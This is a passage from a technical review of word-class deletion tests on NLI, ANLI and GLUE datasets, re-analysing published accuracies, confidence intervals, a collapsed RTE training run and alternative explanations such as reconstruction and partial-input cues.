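For ANLI, Talman and colleagues fine-tuned RoBERTa-large on intact data and removed one word class at a time from the test pairs. The table gives accuracy in per cent, with the retained share in brackets.

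| Test pairs | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intact | 73.8 | 48.9 | 44.4 |
| No conjunctions | 70.2 (0.91) | 49.0 (1.01) | 46.5 (1.19) |
| No pronouns | 69.6 (0.90) | 49.7 (1.05) | 45.0 (1.05) |
| No determiners | 69.5 (0.89) | 49.4 (1.03) | 45.0 (1.05) |
| No adverbs | 67.1 (0.83) | 49.6 (1.04) | 43.8 (0.95) |
| No adjectives | 60.2 (0.66) | 45.1 (0.76) | 45.0 (1.05) |
| No numerals | 58.7 (0.63) | 43.8 (0.67) | 45.1 (1.06) |
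| No verbs | 54.6 (0.53) | 44.7 (0.73) | 39.3 (0.54) |
| No nouns | 43.7 (0.26) | 36.0 (0.17) | 32.4 (−0.08) |

Comparing the raw drops in accuracy would rank the datasets wrongly. Removing nouns lowers BERT's accuracy on MNLI by 13.9 points but RoBERTa's on ANLI's second and third rounds by only 12.9 and 12.0 points, which would make MNLI look more demanding. The drops on ANLI are smaller because RoBERTa's accuracy had less room to fall. With the nouns left in, it was only 11.1 points above chance in the third round, which is less than BERT lost on MNLI.

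| Nouns removed from the test pairs | Accuracy above chance before | Fall in points | Retained share | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 50.4 | 13.9 | 0.72 | 0.70 to 0.74 |
| ANLI round 1 | 40.5 | 30.1 | 0.26 | 0.18 to 0.33 |
| ANLI round 2 | 15.6 | 12.9 | 0.17 | −0.02 to 0.37 |
| ANLI round 3 | 11.1 | 12.0 | −0.08 | −0.32 to 0.16 |

The intervals treat the accuracies before and after deletion as independent, and they account for the sampling of test pairs but not for variation between training runs. The gap between MNLI and every round of ANLI is far too wide to be sampling error. The intervals for the three ANLI rounds overlap too much to rank the rounds. In the second and third rounds, RoBERTa's accuracy without nouns is statistically indistinguishable from guessing.

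#### Numerals in ANLI

Removing numerals lowered RoBERTa's accuracy by 15.1 points in the first round and 5.1 in the second, but did not lower it in the third. These results can be compared with an independent human judgement. In *ANLIzing the Adversarial Natural Language Inference Dataset*, Williams, Thrush and Kiela (2020) had an expert record what kind of reasoning determined the label of each of the 3,200 development pairs. If p is the share of pairs whose labels depend on numbers, and RoBERTa guesses on those pairs once the numerals are gone, its accuracy should fall by p times the amount by which it originally exceeded chance.

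| Round | Labels that depend on numerical reasoning | Predicted fall | Observed fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40.8% | 16.5 | 15.1 |
| 2 | 38.5% | 6.0 | 5.1 |
| 3 | 20.3% | 2.2 | −0.7 |

The observed falls have standard errors of about two points, so all three are compatible with the predictions. Part of the close match must be luck. The expert annotated the development pairs rather than the test pairs, and counted ordinals such as "third", which are adjectives under the Penn rules. Even so, the match is the best evidence in these experiments that deleting a word class can measure what a dataset requires.

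#### The small gains in rounds 2 and 3

Nine of the 16 results in the second and third rounds are higher than the intact score. Talman and colleagues suggest that removing pronouns, conjunctions and determiners raises accuracy because ANLI's long premises are easier to use without words that carry little content. This does not explain why accuracy also rose without adverbs in the second round, or without adjectives and numerals in the third.

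The largest gain was 2.1 points, in the third round without conjunctions. That test set has 1,200 pairs, so

SE before = √(0.444 × 0.556 / 1,200) = 1.43 points

SE after = √(0.465 × 0.535 / 1,200) = 1.44 points

SE of the difference = √(1.43² + 1.44²) = 2.03 points

95% interval = 2.1 ± 1.96 × 2.03 = −1.9 to 6.1 points

The largest gain in the second round was 0.8 points on 1,000 pairs, with a standard error of 2.24 points and an interval from −3.6 to 5.2. Both intervals include zero, so sampling error alone could have produced the gains.

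A paired test would be more sensitive. With it, the gain of 2.1 points would be significant if answers to fewer than about 14% of the pairs had changed between right and wrong. We can't tell whether this was so without the individual answers, and the largest of 16 results is likely to look impressive even by chance.

The gains may also come from comparing two different models. The intact scores are those Nie and colleagues published for their RoBERTa, while Talman and colleagues fine-tuned their own model with the same scripts and do not report its accuracy on intact ANLI. Five of the eight third-round scores lie between 45.0% and 46.5%, which would be unremarkable if their model scored about 45% on the intact set rather than the published 44.4%. Running it once on the intact test sets would have settled this. The missing baseline barely matters for the noun result, where accuracy falls by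 at least 12 points, but the difference between models could explain most of the gains.

#### Training without nouns

Talman and colleagues trained one further model for ANLI. They removed the nouns from the whole training mixture and tested RoBERTa on intact pairs.

| Nouns removed from the training pairs | Intact training | Without nouns | Retained share |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI (BERT) | 83.7% | 80.7% | 0.94 |
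| ANLI round 1 (RoBERTa) | 73.8% | 57.6% | 0.60 |
| ANLI round 2 (RoBERTa) | 48.9% | 40.3% | 0.45 |
| ANLI round 3 (RoBERTa) | 44.4% | 41.0% | 0.69 |

The paper describes the drop on ANLI as significantly larger than on MNLI and presents it as further evidence of ANLI's quality. The drop is clearly larger in the first two rounds. In the third it is 3.4 points, against 3.0 on MNLI, and the 95% interval for the retained share runs from about 0.4 to 1.0, so that round doesn't show a clear difference from MNLI.

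They also take the 57.6% in the first round as a sign that ANLI still contains something a model can exploit. This inference is weak, because Nie and colleagues report that a RoBERTa trained on intact SNLI, MNLI and the fact-checking dataset FEVER, with no ANLI pairs, scored 54.0% on the same test. Most of the 57.6% could therefore come from a general grasp of the task that RoBERTa can acquire from other datasets.

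### Is ANLI the better dataset?

Talman and colleagues base their claim mainly on the results for nouns and verbs, with support from a test in which they shuffled ANLI's words. By their criterion of a large fall in accuracy, the results across all eight word classes are mixed. ANLI's first round retains less accuracy than MNLI for every class except adverbs, but the second round retains more than MNLI for four classes, and the third for six. The case for ANLI therefore depends on which words are removed, although the margins of error in the second and third rounds are too wide to show that MNLI is the better dataset.

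The experiments also differ in much more than the dataset:

| | MNLI experiment | ANLI experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Model | BERT-base | RoBERTa-large |
| Training data | MNLI | SNLI, MNLI, FEVER and ANLI |
| Passes through the training data | 10 | 2 |
| Premises longer than 20 words | 37% | 98% to 100% |
| Nouns deleted per test pair | 8 | 23 to 28 |

Any of these could change the retained share. A larger model might be better at working around gaps, or it might have learned to make more use of nouns. Ten passes through MNLI might have made BERT more reliant on MNLI's cues than two would have. Longer premises also lose more words. Per deleted word, removing nouns led to a smaller loss of correct answers in ANLI's first round than in MNLI, at 1.1 answers per 100 compared with 1.7. That comparison understates the effect on ANLI, because deleting more nouns can't lower the score further once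 an answer is wrong, but it shows how much the conclusion depends on the choice of measure.

#### Pairs written to fool RoBERTa

The RoBERTa models that served as the workers' opponents in the second and third rounds scored 19.3% and 20.4% on the resulting tests, well below chance. Further training on ANLI raised RoBERTa's scores to 48.9% and 44.4%. XLNet, a model of the same period that nobody had used as an opponent, reached 50.7% and 48.3% after training on the same data. Nie and colleagues concluded that the workers had found examples RoBERTa generally struggles with. *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair* (2021) also reports that ANLI was harder for all models, with signs of an extra disadvantage for the opponent.

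This complicates the corruption test. If RoBERTa relied on some cue, workers could fool it by writing pairs in which that cue pointed to the wrong label. Using the cue would then do little to raise RoBERTa's score on the finished test set, with or without the nouns. Another model might benefit from different cues that the workers had no need to avoid. A low score for RoBERTa is therefore weaker evidence about the dataset than the same score for a model that was not used to make it.

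#### What RoBERTa had to lose

The hypothesis-only results raise a further doubt, because in every round RoBERTa scored lower with both sentences stripped of nouns than with the intact hypothesis alone. So deleting nouns disrupted the comparison between premise and hypothesis, but RoBERTa also lost some of the accuracy it can reach without making that comparison.

In ANLI's third round, seeing the premise added only 1.6 points, so the 12-point fall can hardly be due mainly to lost inference, unless the full model was solving quite different pairs from the hypothesis-only model. Lost cues in the hypothesis and the unfamiliar look of the damaged text are more likely causes. The second round is much the same. The first round is more informative because the premise added 24 points there.

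The case for ANLI thus depends mostly on its first round, where RoBERTa made real use of the premise and workers wrote examples to fool BERT. The retained share for nouns is 0.26, much lower than MNLI's 0.72, and some of that difference would probably remain in a better-matched experiment.

Most of the matching would take little work. The RoBERTa model in the ANLI experiment was also trained on MNLI, so Talman and colleagues could have tested it on MNLI without nouns and removed the differences in model and training data without further training. Restricting the MNLI test to premises of more than 20 words would have reduced the difference in length. For the second and third rounds, XLNet would be a fairer choice than RoBERTa.

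## Applying the test to other datasets and spotting invalid runs

In 2022 Talman and colleagues extended the test beyond NLI to eight of the nine tasks in GLUE, a collection of English language-understanding benchmarks. They left out the ninth, WNLI, because its development set is adversarial. Eight tasks, eight word classes and three settings gave 192 results. Each time, they fine-tuned RoBERTa-base for three passes over the training data and tested it on the development set.

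| Task | What the model has to decide | Measure | Intact score |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoLA | Whether a sentence is grammatical | Matthews correlation | 64.05 |
| MNLI | Entailment, neutral or contradiction | Accuracy | 87.89 |
| MRPC | Whether two news sentences are paraphrases | Accuracy | 88.73 |
| QNLI | Whether a sentence contains the answer to a question | Accuracy | 92.64 |
| QQP | Whether two questions from the website Quora mean the same | Accuracy | 91.32 |
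| RTE | Whether one sentence entails another, yes or no | Accuracy | 70.04 |
| SST-2 | Whether a sentence from a film review is positive or negative | Accuracy | 94.61 |
| STS-B | How similar two sentences are, on a numerical scale | Pearson correlation | 90.08 |

Both correlations are multiplied by 100, so 0 means no relation to the correct answers and 100 means perfect agreement. The study gives exact scores only for nouns and verbs:

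| Task | No nouns: corrupt-train | Corrupt-test | Corrupt-both | No verbs: corrupt-train | Corrupt-test | Corrupt-both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoLA | 39.72 | 17.75 | 34.33 | 23.26 | 4.30 | 20.22 |
| MNLI | 85.64 | 72.85 | 77.46 | 86.95 | 77.61 | 80.32 |
| MRPC | 86.27 | 82.35 | 80.15 | 85.54 | 85.54 | 85.05 |
| QNLI | 89.13 | 71.02 | 82.02 | 92.00 | 87.41 | 90.15 |
| QQP | 86.69 | 72.57 | 84.17 | 89.49 | 86.01 | 89.05 |
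| RTE | 47.29 | 53.79 | 47.29 | 65.34 | 65.70 | 65.34 |
| SST-2 | 94.04 | 87.27 | 88.76 | 93.69 | 89.33 | 89.56 |
| STS-B | 81.67 | 56.12 | 63.52 | 87.63 | 85.54 | 86.22 |

Talman and colleagues concluded that most GLUE tasks don't require a model to understand the sentences. The table supports this conclusion less well than it seems to, because a drop in score means different things in different tasks, and at least one of the models had learned nothing.

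The MNLI row is the most reliable. Without nouns in the test pairs, RoBERTa kept (72.85 − 33.33) / (87.89 − 33.33), or 0.72, of its accuracy above chance. BERT kept the same share in the earlier study, and without verbs both models kept 0.81. BERT trained for ten epochs and RoBERTa for only three, so long training is unlikely to explain why BERT did so well on damaged MNLI pairs. *Shortcuts or Memorisation?* (Talman and Chatzikyriakidis, 2026) repeated the noun experiments with three random seeds for each model, and every MNLI score was within 0.6 points of the original.

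The setting affects how the datasets compare. QQP lost more points than MNLI when only the test data lacked nouns (18.8 against 15.0), but fewer when the training data lacked them too (7.2 against 10.4).

### Tasks where deletion changes the correct answer

CoLA's labels depend on whether a sentence is well formed, and deleting word classes destroys that property. *MosaicBERT* (2023) quotes "The higher the stakes, the lower his expectations are" as an acceptable sentence and "Mickey looked up it" as an unacceptable one.

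| After deletion | Label in the data | Correct label now |
|---|---|---|
| The higher the, the lower his are. (no nouns) | Acceptable | Unacceptable |
| looked up it. (no nouns) | Unacceptable | Unacceptable |
| Mickey looked up. (no pronouns) | Unacceptable | Acceptable |

A perfect judge of grammar would call almost every sentence without nouns unacceptable. Matthews correlation compares such answers with the labels:

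MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √[ (TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN) ]

TP and TN count the correct "acceptable" and "unacceptable" answers, and FP and FN count the wrong ones. If every answer is "unacceptable", TP and FP are zero, and the score is 0 by convention. The perfect judge would therefore drop from 100 to about 0. RoBERTa dropped from 64.05 to 17.75 without nouns and to 4.30 without verbs, the largest falls in the study. A model that had learned only English grammar would produce the same result, yet the original criterion would rank CoLA as the best dataset in GLUE because of it.

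Corrupting CoLA's training data also teaches the model that "The higher the, the lower his are" is acceptable, so the low scores in corrupt-train partly reflect wrong labels. The points that remain in corrupt-both aren't evidence of artefacts either, because some of the original errors are still visible. For example, "looked up it" still has its pronoun in the wrong place after "Mickey" is removed.

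*DaLA* (2025), a Danish benchmark for the same task as CoLA, consists half of correct sentences and half of corrupted versions of correct sentences. Corrupting a sentence also changes its label, as it would have to in a valid corruption test on CoLA.

STS-B has a subtler version of the problem. Without their nouns, "A nurse is pushing a wheelchair" and "A nurse is pushing a pram" are identical, but the pair keeps its original, lower similarity score. "The nurse slept" and "The nurse complained" lose the only content word they share. Raising every similarity score by the same amount would not affect Pearson correlation, but deletion makes some pairs more alike and others less. The fall from 90.08 to 56.12 therefore reflects both the model's mistakes and reference scores that no longer fit the sentences. The paraphrase tasks, MRPC and QQP, have the same problem, because two sentences that differ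 only in a noun become identical without it.

### A model that gave every pair the same answer

After training without nouns, RoBERTa scored 47.29% on RTE, both on intact pairs and on pairs without nouns. According to the dataset listing on Hugging Face, a site that hosts datasets and models, the development set has 277 pairs, and

0.4729 × 277 = 131

The label counts explain this number. *Fine-Tuning Pretrained Language Models* (2020) gives 53% as the score for always choosing RTE's more common label, which covers 146 pairs and leaves 131 for the other label. A model that always chose the less common label would score 47.29%.

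A coin-flipping model would get exactly 131 pairs right about 3% of the time, and would do so on two independent tests about once in a thousand attempts. Equal scores alone are weak evidence. RTE without verbs also has the same score in these two settings, but that score, 65.34%, means 181 correct pairs, which does not match the number of pairs with either label.

Talman and Chatzikyriakidis also noticed the match and agree that the original run probably predicted a single class. They describe the 131 pairs as entailments, which seems to be a slip. JeremiahZ's RoBERTa model, *roberta-base-rte*, has a verified recall of 0.824 on the same development set. Recall normally refers to the label coded as 1, which in RTE is "not entailment". If 131 pairs have that label, 108 correct answers give a recall of 0.824. If 146 pairs have it, no whole number of correct answers does. The collapsed model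 therefore evidently answered "not entailment" every time.

#### How a training run collapses

RTE has only about 2,500 training pairs and is known for unstable training. Mosbach, Andriushchenko and Klakow (2020), in *On the Stability of Fine-tuning BERT*, call a run failed if its final accuracy is no better than always giving the majority label. They fine-tuned BERT-large on RTE with 25 random seeds. Under the usual recipe of three passes over the training data, the average accuracy was 50.9%, below the majority baseline, although the best run reached 67.5%.

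In the failed runs, the training signal faded before it reached the lower layers of the network, so those layers hardly changed. The training loss stayed near ln 2, or 0.693, the loss of a model that gives both labels a probability of one half. Mosbach and colleagues also cut three larger datasets to 1,000 examples each. Failures became more common, but almost disappeared when the models trained for as many updates as on the full data, so the failures were due more to the small number of updates than to the small number of examples. With 20 passes and smaller steps at the start of training, average accuracy on RTE rose to 67.3%.

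They saw no such instability in BERT-base, so a collapse in RoBERTa-base is slightly surprising. In JeremiahZ's training log, accuracy was also exactly 0.4729 after the first pass, or 156 updates, with a validation loss of 0.702. Accuracy rose to 0.690 after the second pass and 0.798 after the fifth. Talman and colleagues used larger batches, so their three passes came to only about 234 updates, and their model may have stopped training before it had begun to learn. The missing nouns may have slowed its learning, but the accuracy of a model that has not begun to learn doesn't measure how much they mattered.

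The repeat with three seeds did not collapse:

| RTE without nouns | 2022, one run | 2026, mean of three |
|---|---|---|
| Intact baseline | 70.0% | 70.8% |
| Corrupt-train | 47.3% | 62.9% |
| Corrupt-test | 53.8% | 54.0% |
| Corrupt-both | 47.3% | 56.7% |

In corrupt-train, the accuracy loss shrinks from 22.7 points to 7.9, but RTE still seems to depend heavily on nouns. The collapse did not affect the corrupt-test result, because that model was trained on intact pairs. Its 53.8% accuracy means it labelled only three more pairs correctly than it would have by always answering "entailment".

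Four checks would catch a collapsed run:

- Multiply the accuracy by the number of test items and compare the result with the label counts.
- Count how often the model gives each answer.
- Compare the final training loss with ln 2 for two labels, or ln 3 (1.099) for three.
- Repeat the run with other seeds and more updates, and report how many runs failed.

A model that gives the same answer to every test item has not always failed to train. In the 2026 study, four models trained on intact MRPC pairs received only the second sentence of each test pair and scored between 31.5 and 31.7, which matches the share of non-paraphrases in the data. (The study labels these scores F1, but F1 would be zero for a model that never answered "paraphrase", so they must be accuracies.) "Not a paraphrase" is a sensible answer when there is no other sentence to compare. The same models did well on intact pairs.

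#### Checking the intact run

Each task's baseline is a training run too, so it can also go wrong, and a bad baseline affects all 24 of the task's comparisons. RoBERTa's 70.04% on RTE is low compared with five RoBERTa runs in *Why Does Train-Validation Separation Emerge?* (2026), which finished between 75.8% and 78.7%. A weak baseline leaves little accuracy to lose when word classes are removed. On RTE, RoBERTa's baseline was 17 points above the majority label, and the standard error on 277 pairs is nearly 3 points.

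CoLA's published baseline of 64.05 may instead be too high, since the 2026 repeat reached only 58.8. In 2022, removing numerals from CoLA's training and test data seemed to lower the score by 5.5 points, and removing conjunctions by 6.5. If chance raised the baseline by about 5 points, it accounts for most of both drops.

Accuracy on MRPC should be compared with a baseline of about 68%, the score a model would get by always answering "paraphrase". Talman and colleagues describe accuracy on MRPC in corrupt-test as still very high, and it was 82.35% with nouns removed. RoBERTa kept 0.69 of its margin over the baseline in that test, but only 0.57 in the 2026 repeat.

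### Tasks where single words carry the answer

Removing nouns from the test sentences lowered scores on SST-2 by only 7.3 points, but a person might not have done much worse without them either. The sentiment is still clear in a negative sentence that reads "an unclassifiably awful in - and" after the deletion, and in a positive one that describes something as "quite compelling".

In SST-2, "awful" predicts the label because of its meaning, and recognising that meaning is part of the task. An actor's name that happened to occur only in good reviews would be an artefact. Both words could remain after other word classes are removed, and the test can't distinguish between them. Talman and colleagues are right that a model can do well on SST-2 without understanding whole sentences. That is a limit on what the task measures, and collecting the same kind of data more carefully would not remove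 it.

Talman and Chatzikyriakidis found that removing nouns also seemed to do little harm in BioASQ, a set of biomedical questions paired with evidence passages. They took 1,519 yes/no questions, removed words only from the passages, and tested language models that had not been trained on the task. They measured AUC, the probability that a model rates "yes" as more likely for a randomly chosen yes-question than for a randomly chosen no-question. The models kept 88% to 98% of their above-chance performance without nouns in the evidence, and 64% to 89% with no evidence at all.

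Cues in the wording of the questions do not seem to be responsible. A simple classifier that used only that wording scored 64.5% on recent test questions, slightly below the score from always giving the more common answer. The models had probably already learned the biomedical facts. If so, BioASQ is a poor test of whether a model uses the evidence, even though it has no obvious artefact.

### Are sentence fragments a fair test of inference?

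Talman and colleagues accept that sentences without nouns or verbs often express no proposition, so they can't be true or false. They argue that this need not matter in sentiment analysis, and that restricting inference to full propositions is a strong claim. They also point out that MNLI itself contains many fragments, such as those taken from conversations.

A fragment is not necessarily an invalid example. People say things like "Not really", and others draw conclusions from them. Annotators labelled MNLI's fragments as they stood, and Williams and colleagues put every development and test pair through the same five-vote check as SNLI's. But "The of saving" has not been checked this way, and people chose its label for the text as it was before words were removed.

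The defence also weakens the conclusion it is meant to protect. If a reader can still draw an inference from the remaining words, a model may be drawing it too, and its accuracy is no evidence of artefacts. If a reader can't, there are no grounds for treating the original label as correct. Talman and colleagues need the fragments to be meaningful when they defend the experiment, but close to meaningless when they interpret it. Here too, human labels for the corrupted pairs would show which ones still support an inference.

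### ANLI again, and a dataset built with and without cues

Makers of new benchmarks do not seem to have adopted word-class removal as a routine check, and all published uses are in English. The most extensive later use is the 2026 study by Talman and Chatzikyriakidis, two of the test's four inventors.

The ANLI experiment lacked a baseline, so they took the RoBERTa-large model that ANLI's makers had released and ran it on both the intact and the noun-free test sets.

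| ANLI round | Intact | Without nouns | Retained share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73.5% | 46.5% | 0.33 |
| 2 | 49.3% | 34.7% | 0.09 |
| 3 | 45.5% | 33.8% | 0.04 |

The score still drops sharply when nouns are removed. In the third round, the score on the intact data is about a point higher than the published 44.4%, so the small "gains" from deleting conjunctions or pronouns look even more like noise.

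The study also built a dataset with controlled cues, which the test had lacked. Two language models wrote hypotheses for sentences from Wikipedia pages created after 1 September 2026. For some items, the models received the instructions given to MNLI's workers, with MNLI pairs as examples. For others, the instructions ruled out the best-known cues, such as negation in contradictions. Volunteers labelled the pairs without seeing the intended labels, and the study kept only pairs where the volunteers' labels matched the intended ones. That left 168 items in MNLI's style and 148 without the best-known cues, plus 52 pairs made from successive versions of Wikipedia articles. Negation words appear in 39% of the MNLI-style contradictions and in none of the other contradictions.

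Eight language models, none of which could have seen the items before, then labelled them with and without nouns. All eight kept more of their accuracy on the MNLI-style items, with retained shares of 0.50 to 0.75, against 0.37 to 0.57 on the other items. The gap ranged from 4 to 25 percentage points, with a standard error of roughly eight points for each model because the sets were small. The models also all answered the same items, so their agreement is weaker evidence than eight separate experiments would be. Still, this is the most direct support so far for the idea that known cues raise the retained share.

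When only nouns and verbs remained, the order reversed. The seven models tested this way kept 0.42 to 0.59 on the MNLI-style items and 0.62 to 0.74 on the others. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis attribute the reversal to the loss of cue words such as "not" and "never". However, removing those words also changes what a sentence means, and only the MNLI-style contradictions contained negations. The cue-free hypotheses were also longer, which may have left more words for the models to use.

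The cue-free items also give a rough baseline for datasets without the usual artefacts. With all nouns removed, models kept around half of their accuracy above chance on these items, so a retained share of 0.5 on a new NLI dataset would be no reason to suspect that it contains those cues.

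## Finding out what the surviving accuracy rests on

High accuracy after deletion has at least four possible explanations, and artefacts are only one of them.

| Explanation | Why the model still finds the label | Evidence that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| Artefacts | A surviving word or pattern tends to go with the label in this dataset | The model's answer stays the same when an edit to the remaining words changes the correct label |
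| Inference from the remaining words | What is left still gives a reason for the label | People find the label too, and the model's answer changes when such an edit changes the label |
| Reconstruction | The model works out roughly what is missing | The model does better on pairs whose missing words it can predict |
| Irrelevant deletion | The label never depended on the deleted words | The label stays correct when other words take their place |

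Deletion is irrelevant in a pair such as "She left the hospital before dawn" and "She left", because the premise entails the hypothesis whatever she left and whenever she left it. When the deleted words did matter, inference from the remaining words is less secure, because the reader has to assume something about what is missing. A single pair can fit several explanations, and a dataset will usually contain pairs of every kind.

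### Noun-less pairs that BERT labelled correctly

The premise "To be sure, not all are" and the hypothesis "Every single is a" still conflict through their quantifiers. Suppose the full sentences were "not all N are P" and "every single M is a Q". The premise means that some N is not a P. If every N is an M and every Q is a P, the hypothesis implies that every N is a P, which contradicts the premise. Without the nouns, a reader has to assume both conditions to conclude that the sentences contradict each other.

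BERT may have reasoned this way, or it may have learned that "every single" often appears in contradictions. Changing the premise to "To be sure, all are" would help distinguish these explanations. A model that compares the quantifiers should switch to entailment, while one that relies only on "every single" should still predict contradiction.

No such edit is possible for "The, or Where the?" and "The of saving", because the remaining words express no relation that an edit could change. BERT's correct answer, entailment, could come from a cue such as the shortness of the hypothesis, or from luck. If BERT either identifies the label from the input or guesses evenly among the three labels, its 69.8% accuracy without nouns consists of 54.7% identified labels and 15.1% lucky guesses. About 22% of its correct answers would then be lucky, or about two in a list of nine.

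Most of the other pairs that Talman and colleagues list contain both a reason for the label and a possible cue:

| Label | Remaining words | Possible reason | Possible cue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contradiction | "Japanese are joined by" / "Japanese have no between them" | Things that are joined have something between them | "no" |
| Entailment | "intended to help those who review to assess the" / "It is made to help the assess the" | "Intended" and "made" mean nearly the same here | Many shared words |
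| Neutral | "had been found in a" / "was powdered" | The premise doesn't mention powder | An added detail |
| Neutral | "takes so much away from your" / "because it is more important to you" | The premise gives no such reason | A clause with "because" |

Nine pairs are too few to estimate how common each explanation is, and all nine come from BERT's correct answers. But they show that a correct answer on a pair with words removed is weak evidence of an artefact, even when the pair contains one.

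### Editing the premise or inventing the nouns

Srikanth and Rudinger (2022), in *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't*, tested whether models follow cues in the hypothesis. They chose SNLI pairs that a simpler model had labelled correctly, either from the hypothesis alone or from the words without their order. They then rewrote each premise so that a different label became correct. For example, one hypothesis describes a little girl riding her ox in a desert. They moved the premise's setting from a green field to the Sahara, which changed the correct label from contradiction to entailment.

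Srikanth and Rudinger made 50 edits for each of the six possible changes of label. RoBERTa, trained on ordinary SNLI, labelled an average of 73% of the edited pairs correctly, while a bag-of-words model scored 16%. They describe RoBERTa's accuracy as consistently above 70%, but it was only 42% on pairs edited from neutral to entailment. Their main conclusion still holds, which is that a strong hypothesis-only baseline proves only that a model could ignore the premise.

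To apply the method to sentences without nouns, we would change "joined by" to "no longer joined by" in the pair about the Japanese. "Have no between them" would then follow from the premise, and a model that relied on "no" as a sign of contradiction would get it wrong. Only the cues that survive the deletion need checking. *Measuring and Improving Attentiveness to Partial Inputs with Counterfactuals* (2023) gives "no", "sleeping" and "cat" as words that writers often used in contradictions, and only "cat" disappears with the nouns.

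A changed answer does not prove that the model reasoned, because an artefact can involve both the premise and the hypothesis. *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines* (2019) reports that adding one premise word to the hypothesis let a classifier solve 15% of the SNLI examples that it could not solve from the hypothesis alone. An edit that replaces such a word could change the model's answer without any inference.

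Invented nouns offer a stricter test. *WUGNECTIVES* (2025) uses them to check whether language models can draw conclusions from connecting words. From "Although I prefer wugs to daxes, I hate leafy vegetables", a reader who has never heard of wugs can infer that they are leafy vegetables. *DERELAB* (2026) also uses invented words, to stop models from answering with remembered facts.

For the quantifier pair, two versions would be useful:

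- Matching nouns: "Not all wugs are daxes" and "Every single wug is a dax", a contradiction.
- Different nouns: "Not all wugs are daxes" and "Every single blick is a fep", which is neutral.

A model that answers contradiction both times is probably reacting to the quantifiers alone. A model that gets both right can use sentence structure without knowing what the nouns mean. It may still not have used structure on the pair without nouns, where that required assuming that the missing nouns matched.

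### Overlap, paraphrases and sentiment words

In their 2021 study, Talman and colleagues tested whether BERT was relying on the number of words that a premise and hypothesis share. They compared this overlap in each corrupted version of MNLI with BERT's accuracy on that version. Removing nouns reduced the overlap, but they found no clear correlation between overlap and accuracy across the versions, and they concluded that BERT was using other cues.

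That conclusion is too strong, because averages over whole test sets can hide a cue that affects individual pairs. If BERT treats high overlap as a sign of entailment, high overlap will raise its accuracy on entailments and lower it on the other two labels, and these effects could cancel out. A better check would count how often BERT answers entailment at each level of overlap within the noun-less set, separately for each correct label.

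In their 2022 study, Talman and colleagues looked for surviving cues in the two GLUE tasks least harmed by deleting words from the test data. For MRPC, the news paraphrase task, they searched the sentence pairs with nouns removed for words that PPDB, a large paraphrase dictionary, lists as equivalent. They found at least one such match in 76% of the pairs that RoBERTa had labelled correctly.

Interpreting this figure requires the same figure for the pairs RoBERTa got wrong. Its accuracy of 82.35% on MRPC's 408 development pairs means 336 correct answers and 72 errors, so about 255 of the correct pairs contained a match. If 55 of the 72 errors also contained one, the rate would be 76% in both groups, and the matches would not explain RoBERTa's accuracy. If only 20 did, the rate among errors would be 28%, and the matches would be a plausible explanation for the accuracy.

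A surviving match between the two sentences is a reason to answer "paraphrase", so it can't explain why RoBERTa correctly rejected a pair. In the study's own example of a non-paraphrase, both sentences mention Mann's "deep love of Brazilian music".

For film reviews, Talman and colleagues used NRCLex, a program that looks up the emotional associations of words. It found the correct sentiment in 383 of the 761 noun-less sentences that RoBERTa had labelled correctly. When adjectives were removed too, RoBERTa still labelled 672 of the 872 sentences (77%) correctly, but NRCLex found the correct sentiment in only 125 of them.

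With two possible answers, a match in half of the sentences is no better than chance, although NRCLex can also find no sentiment. NRCLex is also crude, and labelled one of the study's two example sentences positive even though it calls something "unclassifiably awful". RoBERTa may have detected sentiment that NRCLex missed, so the unexplained answers aren't necessarily due to artefacts.

### Testing for reconstruction

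The 2022 study's masking test, described earlier, also covered verbs:

| Masked word | Rest of sentence intact | Other words of its class removed |
|---|---|---|
| First noun | 34.1% | 14.7% |
| First verb | 66.4% | 31.1% |

Verbs are easier to restore than nouns, and removing them also lowers RoBERTa's accuracy on MNLI less. This is consistent with models filling in missing words, but two word classes are too few to establish a connection. MNLI also has fewer verbs than nouns, which could explain the smaller drop.

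The percentages could understate how much reconstruction helps, because a model that guesses "doctor" instead of "physician" counts as wrong, although either word might lead it to the correct label. They could also overstate it, because the mask marked where a word was missing and RoBERTa had to restore only one. If it had to restore two nouns and guessed each independently with the same accuracy, it would get both right only 2% of the time. Talman and colleagues did not check whether the sentences that RoBERTa could complete were also the ones it labelled correctly.

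Research on multiple-choice tests shows how to make that comparison. Balepur, Ravichander and Rudinger (2024), in *Artifacts or Abduction*, gave four language models only the answer options from three benchmarks, without the questions. The models beat the majority baseline in 11 of 12 combinations of model and benchmark. The study then tested three explanations separately:

- For memorisation, it removed everything that distinguished the options, for example by making all four identical. Accuracy rose barely above the baseline, and only once.
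- For cues in single options, it showed the models one option at a time and had them judge whether it was correct. In several cases this could not explain the full score.
- For reconstruction, it had each model guess the missing question and then answer its own guess. As a control, it replaced the guess with a random question from the same benchmark. The guessed question gave better results in 11 of 12 cases.

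The researchers also examined 43 guessed questions that had led the model Llama 2 to the right answer and that one of the options could answer. Of these, 42% meant the same as the original question, but none of the guesses that had led to a wrong answer did.

Balepur, Desai and Rudinger (2025), in *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers*, found a similar contrast in models that write out their reasoning. On ARC, a set of school science questions, the guessed question matched the original in 83% of successful attempts and 9% of failed ones. The 76% figure for MRPC has no such comparison. The contrast still doesn't prove that the guess caused the success, because the researchers could not rule out that a model had seen the question in training. They also found that models sometimes used shallow shortcuts, such as choosing 1.5 because it was the "messiest" number.

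For NLI, the equivalent would be to let a model fill the gaps and label the completed pair, then repeat the test with the gaps filled by nouns from an unrelated pair. Higher accuracy with the model's words than with the unrelated nouns would show that the restored words carried useful information. This control is more important for large language models because they can repair damaged text much better than RoBERTa.

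### Twelve ablations on ten reading tests

Sugawara and colleagues tried to separate these explanations on a larger scale, using reading comprehension tests instead of NLI. They fine-tuned BERT-large on ten datasets and altered the questions or passages in twelve ways, each intended to remove the information that a particular reading skill requires. In five of the datasets the answer is a span of the passage, and the other five are multiple choice.

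The table gives the average share of the original score that BERT kept. These shares are not corrected for chance.

| What BERT received | Trained on intact text | Trained on damaged text |
|---|---|---|
| Only the question word, such as "who", from the question | 53.2% | |
| Function words only | 51.4% | |
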